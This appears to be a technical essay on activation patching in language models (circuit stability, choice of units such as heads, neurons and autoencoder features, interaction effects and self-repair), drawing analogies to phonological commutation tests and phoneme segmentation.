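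Changing the method while keeping the data fixed could have a larger effect. When one of the Llama models completed years, two reasonable combinations of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086.

Other studies from 2026 report varying amounts of overlap between circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task and found average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. In one case, a circuit scored 93 per cent on the version it came from, while a circuit from another version scored 39 per cent on that same version. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds, but for whole components instead of connections. A model has far fewer components than connections, so some of that overlap would occur by chance.

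The circuits are unstable but not arbitrary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives them an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. *Query Circuits* (2025) found a group of connections shared by the circuits for one prompt, for five paraphrases of it and for the whole task. More data also makes circuits more consistent, at least in image models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) increased the number of images from 8 to 128, and the overlap between circuits rose at every step.

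How many pairs a researcher needs depends on the precision required. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a formula for any score between 0 and 1:

number of pairs ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted risk that the true average lies outside it. For a margin of 0.05 and a risk of 5 per cent, the formula gives 738 pairs. It assumes that the researcher draws the pairs at random and fixes their number in advance. Someone who checks the average every hundred pairs and stops when it looks good has a greater risk of error.

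Asiaee therefore recommends confidence sequences, ranges that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The more efficient kind narrows quickly when scores vary little. With it, 102 pairs were enough to establish that 13 heads restore at least 90 per cent of the clean behaviour in the task with two names, and 357 pairs were enough to establish at least 95 per cent. For a set of seven heads, establishing at least 95 per cent took 1,545 pairs.

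These guarantees apply only to the chosen score and population. Asiaee counts any score above 1 as 1 and any below 0 as 0, which hides the extreme results that Miller and colleagues found. The population also includes the interventions. In an image classifier, Asiaee compared a layer of 512 units with a reduced version that kept 256. When Asiaee exchanged a random tenth of those units between two images, on average, the two versions gave the same answer 99 per cent of the time. When Asiaee exchanged half, they agreed only 69 per cent of the time. A larger sample would make either figure more precise, but would not show which exchange is the right test.

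### Rules for choosing pairs

- **Start with small differences.** Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ in one respect when a researcher is still looking for components.
- **Confirm with large ones.** To test a finished circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda vary everything it is supposed to respond to, replace all the components outside it and check that the behaviour survives.
- **Use ordinary prompts where possible.** If no replacement has the same number of tokens, noise is an alternative, preferably at several strengths.
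- **Analyse each sentence pattern separately before combining them.** *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different patterns for the same task activate distinct circuits, which an average would blend together.
- **Choose the measure and the population before looking at the results, and publish the pairs.** The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) assigns a fixed corrupted input to every example, so that differences between methods cannot come from different pairs.
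- **Repeat the search on new samples.** Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100, and would call a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. Their own average of 0.56 falls well short of that.

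## Deciding how large a piece to replace

Before exchanging anything, an analyst has to decide where one piece ends and the next begins. In a syllable such as "tsa", the "ts" could be two consonants or one. Linguists call a combination like this, in which a stop passes into a hissing sound, an affricate. Aspirated stops raise the same question, since the puff of air after a "p" could be part of the consonant or a separate "h".

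In 1934 the linguist Yuen Ren Chao pointed out that analysts can divide such sounds in more than one way. *From non-uniqueness to the best solution in phonemic analysis* (Duanmu, 2017) illustrates this with ten syllables: "pa, ta, ka, ha, sa, pʰa, tʰa, kʰa, tsa, tsʰa". The raised "h" marks aspiration.

| | Fine division | Coarse division |
|---|---|---|
| Consonants | p, t, k, h, s | p, t, k, h, s, pʰ, tʰ, kʰ, ts, tsʰ |
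| Phonemes, including the vowel | 6 | 11 |
| Parts of "tsʰa" | t + s + h + a | tsʰ + a |
| Consonants before the vowel | One, two or three | Always one |

The fine division halves the number of consonants but makes syllables more complicated. Chao thought neither division was best for every purpose, but Duanmu disagrees. The division also affects what an exchange replaces. With the coarse division, "pa" and "pʰa" differ in their first consonant, while with the fine division they begin with the same consonant and "pʰa" has an extra "h".

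Fischer-Jørgensen describes how Trubetzkoy and Martinet each proposed to decide whether a combination of sounds is one phoneme. For Trubetzkoy, it could be one only if it belonged to a single syllable, speakers formed it in one continuous movement, and it lasted no longer than a simple sound. It also had to behave like a single phoneme in some other respect. For example, "pʰ" would meet this last condition if the language had no other combinations of consonants at the start of a word.

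Martinet rejected the phonetic conditions and relied on commutation. He counted a combination of sounds as two phonemes if an analyst could exchange each part for another sound, or for nothing, and as one phoneme otherwise.

The two approaches give different results for Duanmu's syllables. Removing the "s" from "tsa" leaves "ta", and removing the "t" leaves "sa", so by Martinet's test "ts" is two phonemes. The same is true of "pʰ", because "pa" and "ha" are both on the list. By Trubetzkoy's rules each combination could be a single phoneme, since the list contains no other groups of consonants.

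In his test for "pʰ", Martinet assumes that the puff of air is the same unit as the "h" of "ha". Such an assumption is not always safe. The Castilian Spanish "ch" consists of a "t" and a "sh", but "sh" occurs nowhere else in the language. An analyst could count this "sh" as a variant of "s", but Martinet would allow this only if the neighbouring "t" explained the difference between the two sounds, which is hard to establish.

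Another proposal uses grammar to decide whether to divide "ts". English forms "cats" by adding "s" to "cat", which is a reason to divide "ts" in English. Duanmu objects that the results would be inconsistent, because in German a "ts" at the end of a word sometimes contains a grammatical boundary and sometimes does not, so it is unclear whether to divide every "ts".

### Smaller and larger than a phoneme

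Replacing "p" with "b" in "pin" changes one phoneme, but only one of the four relevant features that Akamatsu assigns to that phoneme. Martinet therefore regarded the relevant feature, not the phoneme, as the basic unit of phonology. Speakers produce the features of a phoneme simultaneously, so an analyst cannot cut a single feature out of a recording.

Even a feature can combine several physical properties. Martinet pointed out that voicing includes a certain force of articulation as well as vibration of the vocal cords. He counted these as one feature because they never occur separately in the language.

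The choice of unit can change how linguists describe a language's history. For example, the Indo-European "p" became "f" in the Germanic languages. Jakobson, who worked with features, counted such changes as phonological, but American linguists who worked with whole phonemes counted them as purely phonetic, because the language had not gained a phoneme or changed how its phonemes were distributed among words.

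Zellig Harris introduced "long components", units that could extend over several sounds. In many languages the groups "sp" and "zb" occur but "sb" and "zp" do not, so the two consonants are either both voiceless or both voiced. Harris treated the lack of voicing as one component covering the whole group, and described "sp" as "zb" plus this component. To test voicing in such a group, an analyst would have to replace both consonants at once, since replacing only one would produce a sequence that speakers never use.

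A component could also cover a whole word. Navaho speakers form the hissing sounds in a word either all with the tip of the tongue or all with the blade just behind it, so Harris needed to mark the position only once. With this and other changes, he reduced an earlier list of 36 Navaho consonants to 11. But this meant that his components no longer each stood for a single phonetic property. In his analysis of Swahili, one component usually indicates a lack of voicing, but with "l" it indicates that air flows around the sides of the tongue, and with vowels that the tongue is further back.

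### The candidate units in a network

A neural network has built-in units, such as layers and attention heads. Researchers can also define their own units by combining numbers from an activation.

| Unit | What the researcher replaces | What it can lump together or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The residual stream after a layer, or the output of the layer's MLP or attention heads | Lumps together the work of many components |
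| Attention head | The output of one head | Lumps together different signals from one head, and misses signals shared among several |
| Token position | The activations at one token | Misses information spread over several tokens |
| Neuron | One number in an activation | Lumps together unrelated concepts, and misses concepts spread over many neurons |
| Direction or subspace | The part of an activation that lies along one or more chosen directions | Misses information that the network does not store along straight lines |
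| Sparse autoencoder feature | The strength of one feature that a second, smaller network has learned | Lumps together simpler concepts, and misses information that the second network left out |

Dividing a text into tokens raises much the same problem as dividing a syllable into sounds. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied addition in two models. A number such as "17" is one token in Llama 3.1 but two in Gemma 2, one for each digit. A patch at one token therefore replaces the activation for the whole number in Llama but only for one digit in Gemma. The position of the relevant token can also vary between prompts. In a multiple-choice prompt, the token for the correct choice comes later if the question is longer, so a researcher who always patches the tenth token will replace different things in different prompts.

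A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, much as Harris's Swahili component stood for different properties in different sounds. This is one reason researchers, who at first hoped that individual neurons would be the right units, started to look for directions in activation space.

### Exchanging a direction

An activation of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Changing one neuron moves the point parallel to one axis, but a researcher can also move it in a slanting direction that changes many neurons at once. To exchange only what lies along a direction *d*, the researcher calculates:

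new activation = base + (*d* · source − *d* · base) *d*

"Base" is the activation in the run that the researcher is changing, "source" is its counterpart from the other run, and *d* is a direction of length 1. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, with (3, 1) as the base, (1, 5) as the source and (0.6, 0.8) as *d*. The component along *d* is 2.6 for the base and 4.6 for the source, a difference of 2. The new activation is therefore (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6), which matches the source along *d* and the base at right angles to it. To replace a subspace, the researcher exchanges the components along several directions together.

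One way to find a direction is to average the differences between activations on matched inputs. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026) does this with pairs of characters whose pronunciations differ in one respect, such as tone, and match in two others. The pairs resemble minimal pairs, but the researchers then steer the model by adding a chosen amount of the average difference to the activation, rather than copying a value from another run.

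### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search learns the directions from a hypothesis about how the network does a task. Mueller and colleagues give the example of carrying a one in addition. To add 17 and 25, a person adds 7 and 5, writes down the 2 and carries a one to the tens. The hypothesis is that somewhere the model also stores whether to carry. The search has six steps:

1. Write a simple causal model of the task in which the carried digit is a separate variable.
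2. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates to exchange.
3. Start with a random rotation of the activation space. This replaces the original axes with new ones, each of which can combine many neurons.
4. Run the network on a base input, such as 17 + 25, and a source input, such as 30 + 47. Rotate both activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate the result back and let the network continue.
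5. Make the same exchange in the causal model. Since 30 + 47 has nothing to carry, the causal model now gives 32 for 17 + 25, not 42. If the network does not also answer 32, adjust the rotation to make that answer more likely. Leave the network's own weights unchanged.
6. Repeat this with many pairs, then test the finished rotation on new ones.

The exchange in step 4 is:

new activation = *R*ᵀ (*m* ⊙ *R* source + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *R* base)

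*R* is the rotation and *R*ᵀ reverses it. The list *m* has a 1 for each coordinate to exchange and a 0 for each coordinate to keep, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If *m* contains a single 1, this is equivalent to the earlier formula for exchanging one direction.

The usual score is the percentage of new pairs on which the network and the causal model give the same answer after the exchange. With this search, the researcher doesn't have to choose neurons in advance, but still decides where to look, how many coordinates to exchange and which variable to look for. Training can also produce a subspace that gives the predicted answers but isn't the one the network normally uses.

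### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for units without a hypothesis about any particular task. It is a small network that learns to approximate an activation as a sum:

activation ≈ constant + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training rewards an accurate approximation and usually penalizes many active features, so most strengths are zero on any one input. To patch a feature, a researcher replaces its strength with the strength from another run. This method cannot patch anything the sum fails to capture.

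The researcher has to choose how many features the autoencoder will have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested how this choice affects the result by training eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

They compared the 1,536-feature autoencoder with the 768-feature one, counting two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Of the larger autoencoder's features, 657 had no match in the smaller one, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller autoencoder reduced its average squared error by almost 10 per cent, which suggests that the smaller one had been missing information.

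These 657 features are 43 per cent of the larger set, but *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024) gives 35 per cent for the same features, and *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) gives about a third. The share also depends on the threshold of 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary.

Some features in larger autoencoders are combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues explain why with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square, or it could have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The penalty on active features favours the set of nine. As with Duanmu's syllables, the choice is between a few units that combine and a larger number that occur alone. No single feature in the set of nine represents "blue", so a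 researcher who patches one feature at a time will not find a general unit for colour.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, words that begin with a capital "E" and several other things. These simpler features accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions.

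The number of features in an autoencoder affects which units a researcher finds, but for a given number the results are fairly consistent. When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size, 94 per cent of the features matched, which would be very unlikely if the directions were arbitrary. Lin and Liu therefore go too far in arguing that, if there is no single correct set of features, the directions an autoencoder learns are arbitrary.

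### A benchmark for methods and units

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has one track that compares methods for finding circuits and another that compares methods for finding a specific variable, such as the carried digit. Both tracks use indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The second track also uses questions about cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), all much less capable than current models.

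In the circuit track, each method produces circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections upwards. The main score measures the average difference between these circuits' behaviour and the full model's, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues applied a gradient-based method both to connections and to whole components.

| Task and model | Connections | Whole components | Random circuits |
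|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Indirect objects, Llama 3.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Part of this advantage comes from the way the benchmark measures size. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, so circuits of whole components reach the size limit quickly. Whole components also usually do worse on a second score, which is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that, with the same method, whole components scored 0.42 for Llama 3.1 on indirect objects, compared with 2.08 for connections. In these results, whole components did better only on multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For Llama, they scored 1.87, compared with 1.05 for connections.

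Real patches on individual connections were not always better than estimates. On the indirect-object task, they had the best main score for GPT-2 small, 0.02, but for Qwen 2.5 they scored 0.49 while the gradient-based method scored 0.03. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the real patches because these patches take so long to run. They also note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many.

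The second track compares the units inside an activation. The table gives the percentage of exchanges in Llama 3.1 that had the predicted result, averaged over layers. Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most.

| Unit | Position of the correct choice | Letter of the correct choice | Carried digit | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from distributed alignment search | 78 | 90 | 52 | 69 |
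| Selected neurons | 57 | 85 | 52 | 64 |
| Selected principal components | 65 | 49 | 47 | 65 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 56 | 74 | 41 | 64 |
| Whole activation | 49 | 74 | 35 | 52 |

Distributed alignment search did best or tied for best on all four variables. This was expected, because it is the only method that learns its directions from the hypothesis. More surprisingly, autoencoder features did no better than neurons, even though researchers developed these features largely because neurons were hard to interpret.

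Results differed greatly between layers, which the averages don't show. Exchanging the whole activation transferred the letter of the correct choice 100 per cent of the time in the best layer, but transferred its position at most 69 per cent of the time. To transfer the position alone, the patch has to make the model choose whatever letter stands at that position in the base question, but replacing the whole activation often transfers the source question's letter as well.

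No unit worked well for the carried digit, and in Gemma 2 the results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a variable for the carried digit, or may store it in a form that linear directions cannot capture. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the hypothesis is wrong or the choice of unit is.

Mueller and colleagues also returned to the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which send both the name and the position of the repeated person. The best division by whole heads assigned the position to three heads and the name to the fourth. Using learned subspaces within the heads instead reduced the squared error in the predicted logit difference from 2.26 to 1.93 for the position and from 2.67 to 2.19 for the name. The boundaries between heads therefore match the two signals only roughly.

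Later in 2025, a team in the shared task added a nonlinear step to distributed alignment search. For Llama 3.1, this raised the score for a city's continent from 75 to 84 per cent and the score for its country from 58 to 70. The score for the carried digit did not improve; it was 53 per cent, compared with 54 before. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* warns that very flexible transformations can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not have, so the higher scores need further checks.

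### Exchanging phonetic contrasts inside a network

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) describes an experiment very close to a commutation test, on a network that repeats words. The network's encoder turns a word into an internal state, and its decoder produces the word from that state. The researchers edit the state as if one phoneme had been different and check whether the decoder produces the new sequence. They start from real words and from altered versions that differ in one phoneme. The network repeats both correctly without the edit, so any mistake afterwards must come from the edit. All the other phonemes must also stay the same, so the test can detect edits that disturb the rest of the word.

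Text models can also use information about sounds. To choose between "a" and "an", a model must predict whether the next word begins with a vowel sound. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), steering along one direction for this property reversed up to 84 to 90 per cent of the choices in three models. The effect was strongest in the late layers.

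*[b] = [d]* (2026) concerns models trained on recorded speech. The researchers added different amounts of a voicing direction to a model's internal representation of a "b" and converted the result back into sound. Negative amounts made the vocal cords start vibrating later after the consonant's release, while large positive amounts made them start before it. The sound changed gradually, with no sudden switch from "b" to "p". Such a direction therefore corresponds to a continuous scale, and researchers would still need listeners to find where on it one phoneme ends and the other begins.

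## When a part matters but replacing it changes nothing

If two parts of a system can do the same job, replacing either one alone changes nothing, although replacing both would change the outcome. An analyst who replaces only one may wrongly conclude that it has no role in the outcome.

### Two switches and a lamp

Suppose two switches, A and B, control a lamp. The output is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Both switches are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Either switch alone can light the lamp in an OR circuit, but both must be on in an AND circuit.

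Noising A means turning it off while B stays on. Denoising A means turning it on while B stays off.

| | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Both on (clean) | 1 | 1 |
| Both off (corrupted) | 0 | 0 |
| A off, B on | 1 | 0 |
| A on, B off | 1 | 0 |
| Noising effect of A | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Denoising effect of A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The results for B are the same. Noising alone would therefore show no role for either switch in the OR circuit, and denoising alone would show none in the AND circuit.

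Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the two measures differ by exactly one further quantity, the interaction effect:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction effect

interaction effect = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(corrupted)) + Y(corrupted)

The interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR circuit and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the AND circuit. A negative value means the component contributes less when the rest of the system is in its clean state, and a positive value means it contributes more.

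Using both directions solves the problem for two switches, but not in general. Suppose a lamp has three switches and lights up when at least two are on. If all three are on, turning one off leaves the lamp lit, so the noising effect is 0. If all three are off, turning one on leaves the lamp dark, so the denoising effect is also 0, and so is the interaction effect. The lamp depends on all three switches, but replacing one at a time doesn't show this in either direction.

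### Interaction effects in transformers

In a transformer, a patched component's output is always added to the residual stream, which also carries information that bypassed the component and that the patch leaves unchanged. Later layers process the sum. Because these layers are nonlinear, the effect of the patch can depend on the unchanged information.

Suppose the output is the component's value multiplied by the value that bypasses it. If both values are 0 in the corrupted run and they are 2 and 3 in the clean run, the interaction effect is 6. Halving the clean values to 1 and 1.5 reduces the effect to 1.5, a quarter of its previous size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that, in general, the interaction effect cannot exceed the size of the change in the component, times the size of the change in what bypasses it, times the greatest curvature of the later computation between the two runs.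 If the later computation is linear over that range, the interaction effect is zero however large the changes are.

Similar prompts tend to keep the interaction small because they produce similar activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads in several models by their noising effects and by their denoising effects, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

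| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a verb agree with its subject | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Choosing between two names | The names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Completing a later year | A more substantial change | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Choosing between two names | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
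| Choosing between two names | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | A more substantial change | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

This helps explain why Vig and colleagues found nearly equal noising and denoising effects in their 2020 study of gender bias and assumed there was no interaction. They had changed a single pronoun in the relevant prompts.

Choosing very similar prompts does not always solve this problem, however. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so replacing the outputs of heads that detect the repetition changes little. In this case, noising ranks all four induction heads of the indirect-object circuit below the top 26, whereas one of them ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

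Researchers often test their methods on transformers compiled from known programs, where they know the right answer in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs, and in 99 of them the interaction effect was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. The compiler, Tracr, stores each variable in its own set of directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effect of a component and the effect of what bypasses it usually add up. A method can do well on most of these programs without being tested on the problem in the OR circuit.

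### What each ranking misses

The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is an example from a trained model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt.

Noising understated the importance of heads that supply the name. The head with the largest denoising effect, a name mover, scored 2.58 under denoising but only 0.29 under noising, because its interaction effect was −2.28. It fell from first place to twelfth. Four of the backup name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

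Denoising underestimated the importance of heads that support other heads. All nine of the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising, at 19th. Restoring their signal that a name is repeated has little effect in a prompt that contains neither "Mary" nor "John".

So a researcher who picks the top 26 heads by either measure alone will leave out part of the circuit. Taking the heads that score well on at least one measure would do better, but it would still miss a case like the lamp with three switches.

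### How Wang and colleagues found the backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three known name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

They then repeated their search for heads that act directly on the logits, with the name movers knocked out, and selected the eight with the largest effects. Before the knockout, four of these had closely resembled name movers, two had attended equally to both names and copied them, one had attended more to the first mention of the subject, and one had seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

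Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the replacement more closely in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their original outputs, so that the heads could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

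### Self-repair in larger models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2 small.

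McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They knocked out the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time by replacing it with the output from another prompt, and averaged over 15 replacements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer.
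- The total effect is how much that logit changes after the knockout, when later layers can respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of knocking out a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because knocking out a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In one example, knocking out the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less when a layer that promoted that answer was missing. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the loss.

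Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component reacts by subtracting 0.7. Knocking out the earlier component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the component's direct effect was 1 and no other component took over its role. At layer 23 of the model's 32, where the size of the response followed the size of the loss most closely, almost all of the response was the loss of this kind of subtraction. Only the response in layer 20 resembles a backup taking over.

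Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They studied models from several families, using up to a million tokens for each. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but knocking it out lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

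Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. There was some self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention heads or MLPs after them. The only thing left to respond was the rescaling of the final vector before the model computes its logits. Knocking out a head usually makes this vector smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains:

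change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S and S′ are proportional to the size of the vector before and after the knockout. If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. Shrinking the vector by about 2 per cent therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution.

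Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to limit some extreme percentages to between 0 and 100. Individual neurons can also make up for part of the effect. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the final layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt.

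To explain why a network would have spare heads, Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same task, and that the earliest one to detect that the task needs doing also signals that it is done. If a researcher knocks out that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task. As evidence, they gave the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began to copy names. But induction heads and previous token heads did not seem to have replacements, so the idea cannot apply to every task.

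### Reserve parts or standing opposition

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the parts that seem to compensate after a knockout were already counteracting the missing part, and that the knockout merely releases this opposition.

A knockout measures the response at a single point, so it cannot distinguish a part that switches on after a failure from one that was opposing the signal all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal by varying amounts. They asked four models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false version. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the model's total effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to a chosen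 dose, λ, where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between.

At each dose, they measured how much some other part of the model contributed to the right answer. They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ

For example, with a baseline of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5, a part contributes −1 at the normal dose, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2 at a dose of −1. Its contribution counts against the right answer in the normal run and towards it once the main signal is gone. If the part responded only to a failure, its contribution would instead stay the same at first as the dose fell, and then rise.

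Of 81 parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between with a typical error of 9 per cent of each part's range. This is good evidence of a gradual response, though other smooth curves might fit as well. The researchers chose the 81 parts for having weights that favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of negative slopes may differ elsewhere.

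Ahmad and colleagues also tested the circuit in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found more mixed results for single backup heads. One head lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the normal model and raised it by 0.24 after they knocked out the name movers, which fits the idea of standing opposition. Another raised it by 0.05 in the normal model and by 0.31 after the knockout. But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were knocked out. These three look more like additional name movers whose effect noising had understated than like backups.

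### What it costs to replace parts together

The direct way to find parts that can stand in for each other is to replace them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of replacing a set of components is the sum of their single noising effects plus one term for each group of two or more components in the set. In the OR circuit, both single effects are 0 and the pair's term is +1; in the AND circuit, both single effects are 1 and the pair's term is −1. For the lamp with three switches, the single effects are 0, each of the three pairs adds 1, and the group of three subtracts 2, which gives the correct total of 1.

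These terms can be large. Knocking out the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but knocking out all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was missing, which could not have been predicted from the heads' individual effects.

The number of groups grows very quickly with their size.

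| Number of heads replaced together | Possible groups among 144 heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 8 | About 3.8 trillion |
| Any number | About 2 × 10⁴³ |

Testing pairs of smaller units takes even more runs. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 679 million pairs, and each pair needs its own run for every prompt.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this computation by starting from a set of heads that the researcher already considers important. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with that set in place and once without it, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With the three name movers as the starting set, 141 heads remain, and the procedure takes 284 runs per prompt. In the OR circuit, with A as the starting set, the effect of removing B would grow from 0 to 1 when A is also removed.

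The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

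The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with how much repair each head did in twelve further tests. The correlation was positive in eleven, but it averaged only 0.12. The method also needs the right starting set. A researcher who has missed the name movers cannot use it to find their backups, and trying every possible starting set brings back the work the method was meant to avoid.

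### Exchanges that leave a word unchanged

Phonologists also find differences that matter to a language but not in a particular exchange. Some of these resemble backup components more closely than others.

German distinguishes "d" from "t", but not at the end of a word. "Rad" ("wheel") and "Rat" ("council") both end in a "t" sound, so an analyst who compares only these forms will find no contrast. The contrast returns when the words take an ending, as "Rades" ("of the wheel") has a "d" and "Rates" ("of the council") has a "t". This is neutralization, which Fischer-Jørgensen notes is also called syncretism in Hjelmslev's theory.

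In the OR circuit, the other switch keeps the lamp on. In "Rad", no other sound makes up for the missing contrast, so the word sounds the same as "Rat" and listeners have to rely on the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. Replacing more sounds at once would not help the analyst, who needs to test the same contrast in another position. The nearest equivalent in patching is to try other prompts, since a head that has no effect in one kind of sentence may matter in another.

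Cues that can replace each other are much closer to the OR circuit. English speakers hold the vowel of "bead" longer than the vowel of "beat", and they often voice the final "d" only weakly. Suppose that either a long vowel or a voiced ending is enough for a listener to hear "bead". Then removing only the voicing from a recording of "bead" won't change the word the listener hears, and neither will shortening only the vowel, but doing both will turn it into "beat". Like a researcher who patches one head at a time, someone who tests the cues separately could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

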